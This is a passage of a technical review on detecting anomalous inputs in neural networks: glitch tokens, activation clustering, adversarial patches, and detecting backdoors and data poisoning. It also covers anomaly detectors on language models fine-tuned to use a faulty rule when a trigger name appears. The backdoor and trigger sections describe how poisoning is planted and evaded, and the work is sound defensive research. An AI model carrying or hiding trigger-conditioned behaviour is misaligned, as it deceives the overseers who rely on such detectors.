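A real token need not be exactly at the centre. In GPT-J, several dozen anomalous tokens lie between 0.06 and 0.15 from the centre, so they are at most 0.59 from the centroid in the example. Which of them comes first depends on slight differences in direction, which explains why Rumbelow and Watkins kept seeing the same handful of tokens rather than a single one.

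This is the hubness that one commenter had recognised in the 2023 findings. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni measure hubness by counting how many other points have a given point among their k nearest neighbours. The average count is k. With k = 10, they call a point a hub if its count is at least 100.

Some points are the nearest neighbour of many others, usually because distances in high dimensions become nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues drew random points from a standard normal distribution in 300 dimensions and measured 10,000 distances between them. Most were around 25 and none was below 20. A point at the mean of that distribution would be about √300 ≈ 17.3 from a typical point, which is less than any of the measured distances. A point only slightly nearer the mean than the rest has a smaller advantage, but this is enough to make it the nearest neighbour of many points when all the other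 distances are almost the same.

### Where the anomalous tokens lie

Rumbelow and Watkins published the distances from the overall centroid for three models with the same 50,257 tokens:

| Model | Nearest token | Mean | Farthest token | Position of the anomalous tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 1.53 | 3.39 | 5.57 | many nearest, a few farthest |
| GPT-2-xl | 1.10 | 1.84 | 3.34 | many farthest |
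| GPT-J | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.31 | many nearest |

In GPT-J, " attRot" is the token nearest the centroid, at a distance of 0.062, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is fifth at 0.063. In GPT-2-small, " externalToEVA" is nearest at 1.53, less than half the mean distance. But the twenty farthest tokens in that model include "soDeliveryDate" at 5.41 and "inventoryQuantity" at 5.23, both on Rumbelow and Watkins's list of weird tokens. The twenty also include harmless word endings such as "theless" and "lihood".

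In GPT-2-xl the order is reversed. "rawdownload" is farthest from the centre, at a distance of 3.34, followed closely by control characters and strings like " TheNitrome", while the nearest tokens are "'re", " It", "'m" and " That". If Rumbelow and Watkins had started with this model, looking up the token nearest to each centroid would probably have given them a list of very common words, which they might have found dull and not investigated further.

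Anomalous tokens lie near the centre in only two of the models, so searching there would cover the wrong end of the distance ranking in a third. Rumbelow and Watkins wondered whether closeness to the centre makes a token hard to repeat. GPT-2-xl repeated 43 of 85 anomalous tokens, while GPT-2-small repeated 18 and GPT-J repeated 17. This fits the idea, but it is weak evidence because the three models also differ in size and training.

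Even in GPT-J the rule depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 50 tokens nearest the centroid, 37 are on the list of 141 weird tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins compiled mainly by testing the vocabulary on GPT-3 and ChatGPT, a precision of 74% and a recall of 26%. A looser cut-off finds more of the list but adds far more ordinary tokens. *Mapping the semantic void* (2023), an online essay on the geometry of GPT-J's embeddings, counts about 1,000 tokens closer than 0.9 to the centroid. Even if all 141 were among them, the precision would be only 14%. The essay also counts about 500 tokens farther out than 1.1 and suggests that glitch tokens dominate both groups. The published lists support this only for the tokens near the centroid, since the farthest tokens in GPT-J include "gif", "kids", "cheat" and "journal".

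*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* (2023) tests a more exact version of the idea. A model scores token i by h · uᵢ. If one token's output embedding u₀ is a weighted average of others, with positive weights aᵢ that add up to one, then its score is the same weighted average of their scores:

h · u₀ = Σᵢ aᵢ (h · uᵢ)

An average cannot exceed its largest input, so a token strictly inside the cloud never gets the top score, whatever h the layers produce. At temperature 0, the model can therefore never output that token.

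Checking directly whether a point is inside a cloud in 4,096 dimensions proved too slow, so the experiment drew 3 million random vectors h and recorded which GPT-J token scored highest for each. Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 never came first. In a control run with random embeddings, every token came first at least 16 times. The 510 included 85 of the 133 weird tokens then on the list, a recall of 64% and a precision of 17%. They also included 72 of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are mostly single letters, digits and punctuation marks. GPT models have no trouble repeating a letter, so never coming first doesn't prove that a token is faulty. A token that never came first may also be on the edge of the cloud, in a direction the experiment didn't sample. And GPT-J has separate input and output embeddings, but the essay's argument treats them as one matrix, so the result may describe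 a token's place in the cloud better than it describes what GPT-J can write.

Which tokens appear together is more consistent across models than how far they lie from the centre. " TheNitrome" is among the twenty or so tokens nearest the centre in GPT-2-small and GPT-J and among the twenty farthest in GPT-2-xl, and in all three lists it appears with other weird strings and with single bytes. Of GPT-J's nearest 50 tokens, 13 are not on the weird list. These are the 13 single bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, so they are very unlikely to have appeared in the training data. In other models that have tokens for single bytes, one can locate these 13 and examine the tokens near them, instead of relying on a fixed rule about distance from the centre.

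### GlitchHunter

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes GlitchHunter, a program that relies only on anomalous tokens having embeddings close to one another, wherever those embeddings lie. It tests samples from groups of tokens on the model to find out which groups contain anomalous ones.

The program first builds a graph that links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours. A link from token i to token j at distance d has the weight

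w = exp(−max(0, d − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so that the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. The program chooses σᵢ so that the weights of the 50 links add up to log₂ 50 ≈ 5.64. This puts all tokens on the same footing. A token in a sparse region has links as strong as one in a crowded region, although its neighbours are much farther away.

Next, the Leiden algorithm divides the graph into clusters. It starts with each token in its own cluster, then moves tokens and merges clusters wherever this puts more link weight inside clusters than chance would. A higher value of a setting called the resolution makes the comparison with chance stricter, which gives more and smaller clusters. Li and colleagues set the resolution to 75.

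GlitchHunter then draws 5% of the tokens in each cluster at random and tests them on the model at temperature 0, mainly by asking it to repeat them. It keeps the clusters in which the share of sampled tokens that fail exceeds a threshold r and discards the rest. It then builds a new graph from the remaining tokens and clusters and samples again, repeating until a round discards nothing, and returns the tokens that are left.

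The printed algorithm contains a mistake. It keeps a cluster if its share of failures is at least r, but the condition should be "greater than r". Li and colleagues set r to 0, and every share is at least 0, so the printed version would keep all the clusters, stop after one round and report the entire vocabulary as glitch tokens. In the paper's text, the share must "surpass" r, so a cluster stays if at least one sampled token fails. The published results also rule out the printed version, because its precision would equal the share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary, about 7% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

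Even with the corrected rule, the sampling favours clusters with a high proportion of anomalous tokens. Suppose the program draws two tokens from a cluster of 40. If half the cluster is anomalous, the chance that at least one of the two fails is 76%. If only two of the 40 are anomalous, the chance is 10%, and otherwise the program permanently discards both anomalous tokens. Isolated anomalies therefore mostly disappear in the first round.

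Li and colleagues tested GlitchHunter on eight open models. To establish the true glitch tokens, they had each model repeat every token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters, and counted any failure. Their k-means baseline made 50 clusters and reported the one nearest the centre of the embedding space. The table gives precision and recall in per cent:

| Model | k-means: precision | k-means: recall | GlitchHunter: precision | GlitchHunter: recall |
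|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 21.5 | 41.0 | 100.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-2-xl | 24.3 | 40.9 | 100.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.4 | 21.9 | 100.0 | 65.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.9 | 13.7 | 100.0 | 65.5 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 20.9 | 9.6 | 100.0 | 44.7 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 16.1 | 41.9 | 95.5 | 69.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 59.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 60.5 | 11.3 | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| Average | 30.1 | 24.4 | 99.4 | 63.2 |

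The recall is believable given what the sampling misses, but the precision is harder to understand. The program keeps a cluster if even one sampled token fails the test, and it never has to test the rest, so one would expect some ordinary tokens in the result. For Llama 2 7B there were apparently none among about 1,500. Testing every remaining token before reporting it would guarantee this, but the printed algorithm has no such step. On this model GlitchHunter processed about a quarter as much text as a test of the whole vocabulary. That is much more than a single 5% sample needs, but several rounds of sampling could add up to the same amount, so the figure doesn't show whether the program tested the remaining tokens.

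The comparison with k-means also provides little evidence about which clustering algorithm is better. GlitchHunter queried the model thousands of times, while the baseline never queried it and relied on the rule "near the centre". Comparing the algorithms would require running k-means in the same loop of sampling and testing, which Li and colleagues did not do. Their reasons for choosing Leiden are sensible but not based on measurements: k-means depends on its random start, and some alternatives are slow or cope badly with uneven density.

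The baseline's result on GPT-2-xl is also odd. It found 41% of the glitch tokens in the cluster nearest the centre, although Rumbelow and Watkins had found the anomalous tokens farthest from the centroid in that model. Li and colleagues may have measured from the origin, where all coordinates are zero, instead of from the centroid, which is the average of the token embeddings. These points can be far apart. In GPT-J, the origin is 1.72 from the centroid, farther than most tokens are.

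Another baseline labelled a random half of the vocabulary as glitch tokens, so it should have found about half of the real ones, but its average recall was 39.3%. Sampling with replacement would give almost exactly this figure, because some tokens would be drawn more than once and the expected share of the vocabulary drawn would be 1 − e^(−1/2) ≈ 39.3%. The error is harmless for the main result, but it makes the random baseline look worse than it should.

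GlitchHunter also saves slightly less time than Li and colleagues state. They report that it took 72 minutes 41 seconds on average, but the eight times in the same table average 82 minutes 41 seconds. Testing the whole vocabulary took 364 minutes 54 seconds on average, so the saving is about 77%, not the published 80%. The 73% saving in text processed agrees with the printed averages.

GlitchHunter improves on picking one cluster by its position, because it uses the model's behaviour to identify which clusters matter. But its developers produced these results themselves, using settings they chose by trial, and GlitchHunter did poorly in a later comparison.

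### Choosing the settings

**Distance measure.** Many people use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, but it doesn't remove hubs. Rumbelow and Watkins found this when investigating " newcom", an ordinary token that GPT-3 kept writing when they asked it to repeat anomalous ones. They listed the tokens nearest to it by cosine similarity in the three open models and found many anomalous tokens, but the lists for almost any other token looked similar.

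This happens because GPT-J's token embeddings all point in roughly the same direction: they have a length of about 2, and their centroid is 1.72 from the origin. A token at the centroid is therefore more similar to an ordinary token (cosine about 0.87) than two unrelated ordinary tokens are to each other (about 0.75).

Subtracting the centroid from all the embeddings before computing cosines stops the central tokens from crowding the lists, because it leaves them with very short vectors whose directions are little more than noise. Nielsen and colleagues recommend correcting for hubs whenever comparing a language model's internal vectors in this way. The correction is useful for reading clusters by theme, but it can remove the anomalies a search is meant to find. It is safer to keep each token's original distance from the centroid in a separate column and use the corrected distances only to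 interpret the clusters. Subtracting the centroid does not affect k-means with ordinary Euclidean distance, since it moves all the points together.

With few clusters, each is broad and has its centroid near the middle of the cloud, so central tokens are nearest neighbours of every centroid. Increasing the number of clusters moves the centroids outwards, towards their members. Once a centroid passes the 0.71 from the earlier example, the central tokens are no longer among its nearest neighbours, and they may form their own cluster.

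With few clusters, k-means is unlikely to isolate a small group of tokens, because doing so barely lowers the sum J. If 100 tokens sit at GPT-J's centre, with the distances from the example, J is about 50,257 × 0.81 ≈ 40,700, and giving those tokens their own centroid lowers it by only 100 × 0.44² ≈ 19. Splitting a large, varied cluster in two will usually lower it by more. Li and colleagues report that changing k from 50 made little difference to their baseline, but 50 clusters in a vocabulary of 50,257 means about 1,000 tokens per cluster, which is much too coarse to isolate a few dozen. Running k-means with, for example, 50, 500 and 2,000 clusters and reading both the nearest tokens and the smallest, tightest clusters covers both possibilities.

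**Random seeds.** The clustering depends on its random starting point, so a single run can split or merge groups by accident. Repeating the run with different seeds and counting how often each token comes nearest to a centroid gives a more stable list. A high count still isn't evidence of a fault, because the embeddings are the same in every run and a harmless hub will come up as reliably as " SolidGoldMagikarp".

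**Two-dimensional plots.** Li and colleagues based GlitchHunter partly on a plot of Llama 2 7B's tokens, in which they saw glitch tokens gathering in several places. They made the plot with UMAP, an algorithm that arranges high-dimensional points on a flat map while trying to keep neighbours together. Such a map is useful for getting ideas, but reducing 4,096 dimensions to two can separate connected groups or exaggerate the gaps between groups, so clusters should be computed from the full vectors rather than from the map.

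Three-dimensional intuition can mislead in the same way. *Mapping the semantic void* first described GPT-J's tokens as lying where two hollow spheres intersect, one around the origin and one around the centroid, which in three dimensions would form a ring. Readers then pointed out that in high dimensions the tokens' distances from almost any reference point fall in a narrow band, so a similar sphere could be drawn around almost any point.

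To check whether anomalous tokens cluster, one can skip the plot and count, for each known glitch token, how many of its 50 nearest neighbours in the full embedding space are also glitch tokens. In Llama 2 7B, about 7% of the vocabulary failed Li and colleagues' tests, so one would expect three or four by chance.

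## Clustering activations to find unusual groups of inputs

Researchers cluster activations to look for kinds of input on which a model may fail even though every token or pixel is ordinary. They run the model on many inputs, record one layer's activations for each, and look for groups of inputs that the layer represents unusually. Clustering embeddings can't find these failures because it can only identify single tokens.

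Clustering needs one vector per input, but most layers produce several. A language model computes a vector at every token, so the researcher can keep the last token's vector or average them all. An image network computes a vector for each patch of the picture in most layers, and a single vector for the whole picture only in the last few. These vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and distances in so many dimensions are nearly equal, so researchers usually shorten the vectors before clustering them. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by keeping only the few directions in which the vectors differ most. After clustering, the researcher reads through the small clusters that lie apart from the rest and the mixed clusters whose members seem to have nothing in common.

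It is often hard to tell why a cluster's inputs are grouped together. Twenty photographs in a cluster may share a colour, a background and a camera angle, and any of these could be the reason. Input optimisation helps by searching for a picture that produces the cluster's typical activations and ideally contains little besides the features that cause them.

### Optimised pictures of clusters

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, used clustering to separate the different kinds of picture that activate one neuron. Their network sorted photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. For each class, they took the roughly 1,300 training photographs and recorded the 4,096 activations of the layer before the output. They reduced each vector to 50 numbers with PCA, then to two with t-SNE, which has the same purpose as UMAP. They ran k-means with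 ten clusters on the resulting two-dimensional points. They then averaged the pixels of the 15 photographs nearest each centroid and started the optimisation from this blurred average instead of random noise.

For the "bell pepper" neuron, this gave separate pictures of a single red pepper, several red peppers, yellow peppers and green peppers on the plant. Some of the pictures for "grocery store" looked like rows of fruit, and the network gave "custard apple" or "fig" a higher probability for them, probably because many of the training photographs labelled "grocery store" show rows of produce. A strange cluster can come from questionable labels rather than a fault in the network.

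The optimised picture can also hide what is unusual about a cluster. One of the ten pepper clusters contained stuffed peppers, but the optimisation turned their average into an ordinary whole pepper. Perhaps the network had never learned to connect the stuffing with the class, or the two kinds of pepper may share so many details that the search moved from the rare kind to the common one. Someone who looked only at the optimised pictures would have missed the cluster, so it is safer to look at some real members of each cluster as well.

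Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, went from one neuron to a whole layer. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1, which had won the ImageNet competition in 2014, and kept the activation vector of one random patch per photograph. UMAP arranged the million vectors on a flat map. The researchers laid a grid over the map, averaged the vectors in each cell, and optimised one image per cell. If v is the cell's average and h the activation vector of the image, they maximised

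(h · v) cosⁿ(h, v)

The first factor alone would also reward a longer h, and a higher n puts more weight on the direction. To label a cell, they multiplied its activations by the gradient of each class score, which gives a first-order estimate of how much the cell adds to that score.

The grid cells aren't strictly clusters, because their borders don't depend on where the activations form groups. Carter and colleagues also tried k-means and two other clustering algorithms, but thought the pictures of the centroids were harder to interpret. They call this judgement subjective and leave open which approach is better.

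### Errors that the atlas exposed

To find errors, they drew maps for pairs of similar classes, with activations favouring one class on the left and those favouring the other on the right. On the map for "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the diver's side included a round, shiny metal object that the network mostly associated with "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using its locomotive detector to recognise air tanks. On the map for "grey whale" and "great white shark", the shark's side had a pattern resembling a baseball, whose red stitching looks a little like a shark's teeth and pink mouth. On the map for "frying pan" and "wok", noodles appeared on the wok's side, probably because the training data had more photographs of noodles in woks.

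The researchers then checked whether these patterns affected the output. When they pasted a small picture of a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball". They then tested ten sample patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches produced the intended wrong answer in about two photographs out of five, and in about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. Since any patch might work just by covering part of the subject, they compared each one with a patch of random noise. OpenAI's *introducing activation atlases* reports a success rate of 45% for the noodle patch and up to 93% for some other patches designed by hand.

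This is good evidence that the atlas revealed real errors, because the researchers used it to predict which object would mislead the network and what the wrong answer would be. The result does not show how common such errors are. The researchers tested only one model, and they acknowledge that many pairs of classes yield no such patch. Patches made by direct optimisation also fool classifiers far more reliably, so the atlas is more useful for understanding errors than for producing many of them.

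### Clustering explanations instead of activations

A classifier can also give the right answer for the wrong reason, which an accuracy score does not reveal. Psychologists call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) looks for this effect with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters explanations of the classifier's answers.

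Each explanation is a heatmap showing which pixels contributed to the answer. To make one, a program starts from the score of the chosen class and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each neuron j has a relevance Rⱼ, which the program divides among the neurons i that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions zᵢⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

The total stays the same from layer to layer, so in the end each pixel has a share of the score.

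SpRAy shrinks the heatmaps and builds a graph in which more similar heatmaps have stronger links. It then computes the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph. If the graph consisted of four separate pieces, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups are loosely connected to each other, so four small eigenvalues followed by a large jump suggest four groups.

The first case was an older type of image classifier, trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. It recognised horses about as well as a deep network did. SpRAy divided the heatmaps of the horse photographs into four groups. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other surroundings of the sport in another, and on a source tag in the remaining two. The tag was a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. The classifier no longer recognised the horse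 when the researchers cut off the tag, and its answer changed from "car" to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari.

The tag appeared in two groups because one contained portrait photographs and the other landscape ones. A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is, so a single cue can form two clusters if it appears in two places, and two different cues in the same corner could end up in one cluster.

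Lapuschkin and colleagues could already see the tag in individual heatmaps, so this case mainly checked that SpRAy works. Their second case is stronger evidence that SpRAy finds new things. The deep network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of the photographs. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and SpRAy showed that the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. People had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

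Later work kept the method but changed some details. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) draws the map from an intermediate result of the clustering, and treats the number of clusters as a critical choice. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) repeats it on handwritten digits, with half of the zeros coloured red. It notes that Lapuschkin and colleagues never explained why they chose spectral clustering. They may have chosen it because it can find elongated or curved groups, which k-means tends to split.

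### Poisoned training examples

An attacker who can add examples to a model's training data can plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally unless an input contains a certain trigger. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) planted several backdoors and then looked for the poisoned examples. For one, they added photographs of stop signs with a sticker like a yellow note and labelled them as speed limit signs. For another, they added the word "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative.

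The method trains the network on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's activations for every training example. For each label, it reduces each activation vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a relative of PCA, and splits the results into two clusters with k-means. Stop signs with a sticker and real speed limit signs get the same label, but the network reaches that label in different ways, so their activations should differ.

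On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the pixels. On the reviews, the accuracy was 100%. The smaller cluster contained 479 reviews and the larger one 4,798. The most typical words in the smaller cluster were "travelerthehorse", "good" and "fun", which is suspicious for negative reviews.

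K-means with two clusters always returns two clusters, even if nothing is wrong with the data. Chen and colleagues therefore tried three ways to decide whether a split means anything:

- **Size.** Clean classes should split roughly in half, while a poisoned class should have one small cluster. But two of the clean digit classes split 30 to 70, and a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 29 to 71.
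- **Separation.** The silhouette score is high if examples lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other. It was usually higher for poisoned classes, but the warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.
- **Retraining.** A new network, trained without the suspect cluster, classifies the examples in it. The score is the number that get their given label divided by the number that get the most common other label. It was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones.

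Retraining was by far the most reliable of the three methods, and the only one that measures the model's behaviour. The other two measure the shape of the clusters, which depends on many things besides poisoned data.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, avoided clusters and looked for a single direction. For each label, they subtracted the average activation vector, found the direction v in which the remaining vectors varied most, and gave every example the score

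τᵢ = ((xᵢ − x̄) · v)²

where xᵢ is the example's activation vector and x̄ the average. They removed the examples with the highest scores and retrained the network.

This method can fail if the poisoned examples are too few or too close to the clean ones. Suppose a share ε of the examples is poisoned and the average poisoned vector is a distance Δ from the average clean one. The poison then adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If this is large compared with the ordinary variance σ², v will point roughly along that line and the poisoned examples will get high scores. For Δ = 10σ, a share of 5% adds 4.75σ², which is easy to see, but a share of 0.1% adds only 0.1σ². Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε. This guarantee requires a distance of about 11σ for a share of 5% and about 24σ for 1%, although smaller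 distances may be enough in practice.

K-means has the same difficulty. Splitting off the poisoned group lowers the average squared distance to the centroids by only ε(1 − ε)Δ², where ε is the poisoned fraction and Δ is the distance between the two groups' means. K-means therefore leaves rare inputs, such as a few dozen tokens in a large vocabulary, in a big cluster unless they are very far from the rest.

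Tran and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 per class, after adding 250 or 500 poisoned images. Some triggers were a single pixel. In most runs, fewer than ten poisoned images remained after one round of removal. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but after retraining the trigger worked in only 2.0% of cases, down from 74.2%. Applying the method to raw pixels revealed nothing useful. Merging cats and dogs into one class, which makes the clean images more varied, hardly reduced the method's success.

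To achieve this, it removed one and a half times the expected number of poisoned images from every class. When it removed 375 images to catch 250, at least 125 of those removed were clean. This does little harm when cleaning a dataset, since the retrained networks were as accurate as before, but if the goal is a list of anomalies, precision is at most 67%.

Both groups planted the faults themselves and usually poisoned at least 5% of a class, but an attacker may need less. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that attacks on models for program code always succeeded, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) warns that clustering does not separate poisoned examples from clean ones well if the trigger is subtle.

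Faults that nobody planted may be even harder to detect. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines patterns that act like triggers even though the training data was clean. The silhouette scores of image sets with and without these patterns overlapped, and many sets without the pattern scored higher than sets with it. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation for their success, which is that poisoned stop signs stand out because the network has to learn to tell stop signs from speed limits anyway. With an accidental trigger, there may be no such difference to rely on.

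### Language models and trusted data

Most of the image work above dates from 2016 to 2019. For language models, researchers have since turned to a related approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. This method records the model's activations on inputs where it is known to behave well, then flags any new input whose activations differ too much from those. It makes no assumption about what causes the difference, so it could in principle detect faults that nobody has thought of.

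Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names in the role of "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 in the role of "Bob". They trained the detectors only on easy questions with Alice-type names, then tested them on hard questions with new names of both types.

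A typical detector measures the Mahalanobis distance between a new activation vector x and the average μ of the trusted ones:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the trusted vectors, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Dividing by it makes a deviation count for more in a direction where trusted inputs hardly vary. The researchers measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a random Bob prompt gets a higher score than a random Alice prompt. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

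The results depended heavily on the task. The table gives the average over the detectors and the best result for four of the ten tasks:

| Task | Mistral: average | Mistral: best | Llama: average | Llama: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

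At least one detector was perfect on arithmetic, but on sentiment the average detector was no better than guessing, although both models had learned the faulty rule. The best results are also somewhat optimistic, because choosing the best detector requires knowing the right answers. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where little is at stake, but are not ready for cases where a miss would be serious.

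The detectors did better when they could also use the unlabelled test prompts. The best detector that used them averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.852 and 0.762 for the best detector that judged each prompt on its own. The top-scoring method extends the idea of Tran and colleagues and looks for directions in which the new data varies more than the trusted data, so it benefits from seeing many anomalies together. But anomalies were common in this test set, and the advantage would probably shrink if only one prompt in a thousand were anomalous.

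Johnston and colleagues also replaced the activations with the latents of sparse autoencoders. The simplest of these detectors counts how many latents a prompt activates that no trusted prompt had activated. Its mean AUROC on Llama was 0.737, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. The AUROCs of the two detectors had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, so they seem to succeed and fail in the same cases. This gives little reason to expect latents to reveal groups that raw activations miss, although the autoencoders came from the models before fine-tuning and may have had no latent for the new behaviour. Latents may still be a good basis for clustering, because a group is easier to interpret if one can list the latents its members share.

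A prompt can score high even when the model's answer is correct. On some questions, the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer, so Alice and Bob agree. The Mahalanobis detector separated the two types of prompt slightly better on these questions than on the others, with an AUROC of 0.828 against 0.790 on Mistral. It was therefore detecting the model's Bob mode, whether or not this changed the output. For the same reason, an unusual cluster is only a candidate until a behavioural test confirms it. All the successful tests in this section involved changing the suspected cause, for instance by removing the source tag or adding a baseball, and running the model again.

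### Choosing the layer, the reduction and the data

**Layer.** In the atlas of InceptionV1, early layers represent textures, middle layers represent parts such as eyes and leaves, and the last layers come close to the final classes. Sand and water are separate in a middle layer, but near the end they merge into one pattern for "sandbar". An early layer is therefore more likely to group inputs by appearance, and a late one by the answer the model will give. Chen and colleagues got better results from the last hidden layer alone than from several layers together. Johnston and colleagues found that the best layer differed between language models and between detectors. They also combined the scores from all layers, which for one detector on Mistral raised the AUROC on a geography task from 0.732, the average for single layers, to 0.846. Combining layers is a sensible default when nobody knows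 in advance what the fault looks like.

Chen and colleagues got about the same results when they reduced the activations to six, ten and fourteen components, so the number may not matter much when many inputs are poisoned. But the reduction can remove rare anomalies, because PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, and a group that makes up 0.1% of the inputs adds very little. It is worth first calculating each input's distance from the average using the full vectors, and looking at the most distant inputs separately. Averaging can hide anomalies in an activation atlas too. If five of the thousand vectors in a grid cell are anomalous, they contribute 0.5% of the average, and the optimised picture will almost certainly not show them.

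Activations also reflect traits that have nothing to do with a fault. In an earlier version of the test by Johnston and colleagues, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", so detectors could do well by recognising the name. When they added more names, detection became harder or stayed the same on every task but one. Topic, language and length probably have the same effect on clusters, because they usually differ much more between prompts than anything related to a fault. One check is to list the topics and lengths in each cluster before interpreting it. Another is to cluster only prompts of the same kind, as Chen and colleagues did by clustering each label separately.

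The data must also contain the anomaly. If a kind of input occurs once in 100,000, a sample of 100,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. A sample of a million would contain about ten, but clustering is unlikely to separate them unless their activations are extremely far from the rest. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 activations were often enough for an atlas, but this holds only for common patterns.

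Adding optimised inputs to the set can fill some of these gaps, since optimisation can reach activations that no passage in the data produces. But many optimised prompts are gibberish and may form a cluster for that reason alone. The set should also contain random gibberish of the same length, so the researcher can check whether the optimised prompts differ from it.

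## Confirming that a candidate is an anomaly

A candidate token is confirmed as an anomaly only when the model fails a behavioural test on it, such as a request to repeat it. Language models also make mistakes on ordinary input, so a wrong reply alone proves little. The same test is needed on a comparison group of ordinary strings, to show how much more often the model fails on the candidates.

### What a single failure is worth

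Rumbelow and Watkins made this comparison on two GPT-2 models and GPT-J. These models weren't trained to follow instructions, so plain requests to repeat an anomalous token almost never worked, and the failures were weak evidence of an anomaly. Rumbelow and Watkins switched to a three-shot prompt, which shows the model three solved examples before the real case. Each example was a string in quotation marks, an arrow and the same string again. The strings were "Turntable", " expectation" and "215", which covered capitals and lower case, letters and digits, and strings with and without a leading space. The last line contained the test string and ended after the arrow.

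The table shows how many strings of each kind the models repeated:

| Model | Anomalous tokens | Random English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

All three models did much worse on the anomalous tokens, so as a group these tokens are abnormal. A single failure is weaker evidence of an anomaly in some models than in others. GPT-2-small failed on 79% of the anomalous tokens but also on 18% of ordinary words. If 1% of a vocabulary were anomalous and the rest failed as often as ordinary words, only about 4% of the failures would be real anomalies. GPT-J made no mistakes on 200 ordinary strings, so a failure in that model is much stronger evidence. But 200 strings can't rule out an error rate of 1%, which would produce about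 500 false positives in a vocabulary of 50,000.

The nonsense strings show that unfamiliarity alone isn't enough to make a model fail. The tokeniser cuts such a string into several common tokens, and the model copies them one after another. A stricter comparison group would be single ordinary tokens, including word fragments, because they are more like the candidates.

Oddly, GPT-J did worse on the anomalous tokens than GPT-2-xl, a much smaller model. A commenter on the post by Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the cause was untied embeddings, because GPT-J can't learn a good output vector for a token that is rare in its training data. This can only be part of the explanation, since GPT-2-small has tied embeddings and did no better than GPT-J.

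### The sweep of 2023

Rumbelow and Watkins also used repetition to search the whole vocabulary. They put all 50,257 tokens into requests to repeat a string and sent these to davinci-instruct-beta at temperature 0. A program compared the replies with the tokens, ignoring differences such as capitals and quotation marks, which left a few thousand suspects. They then asked ChatGPT to repeat the suspects in lists of 50, as accurately as possible, after which 374 tokens remained.

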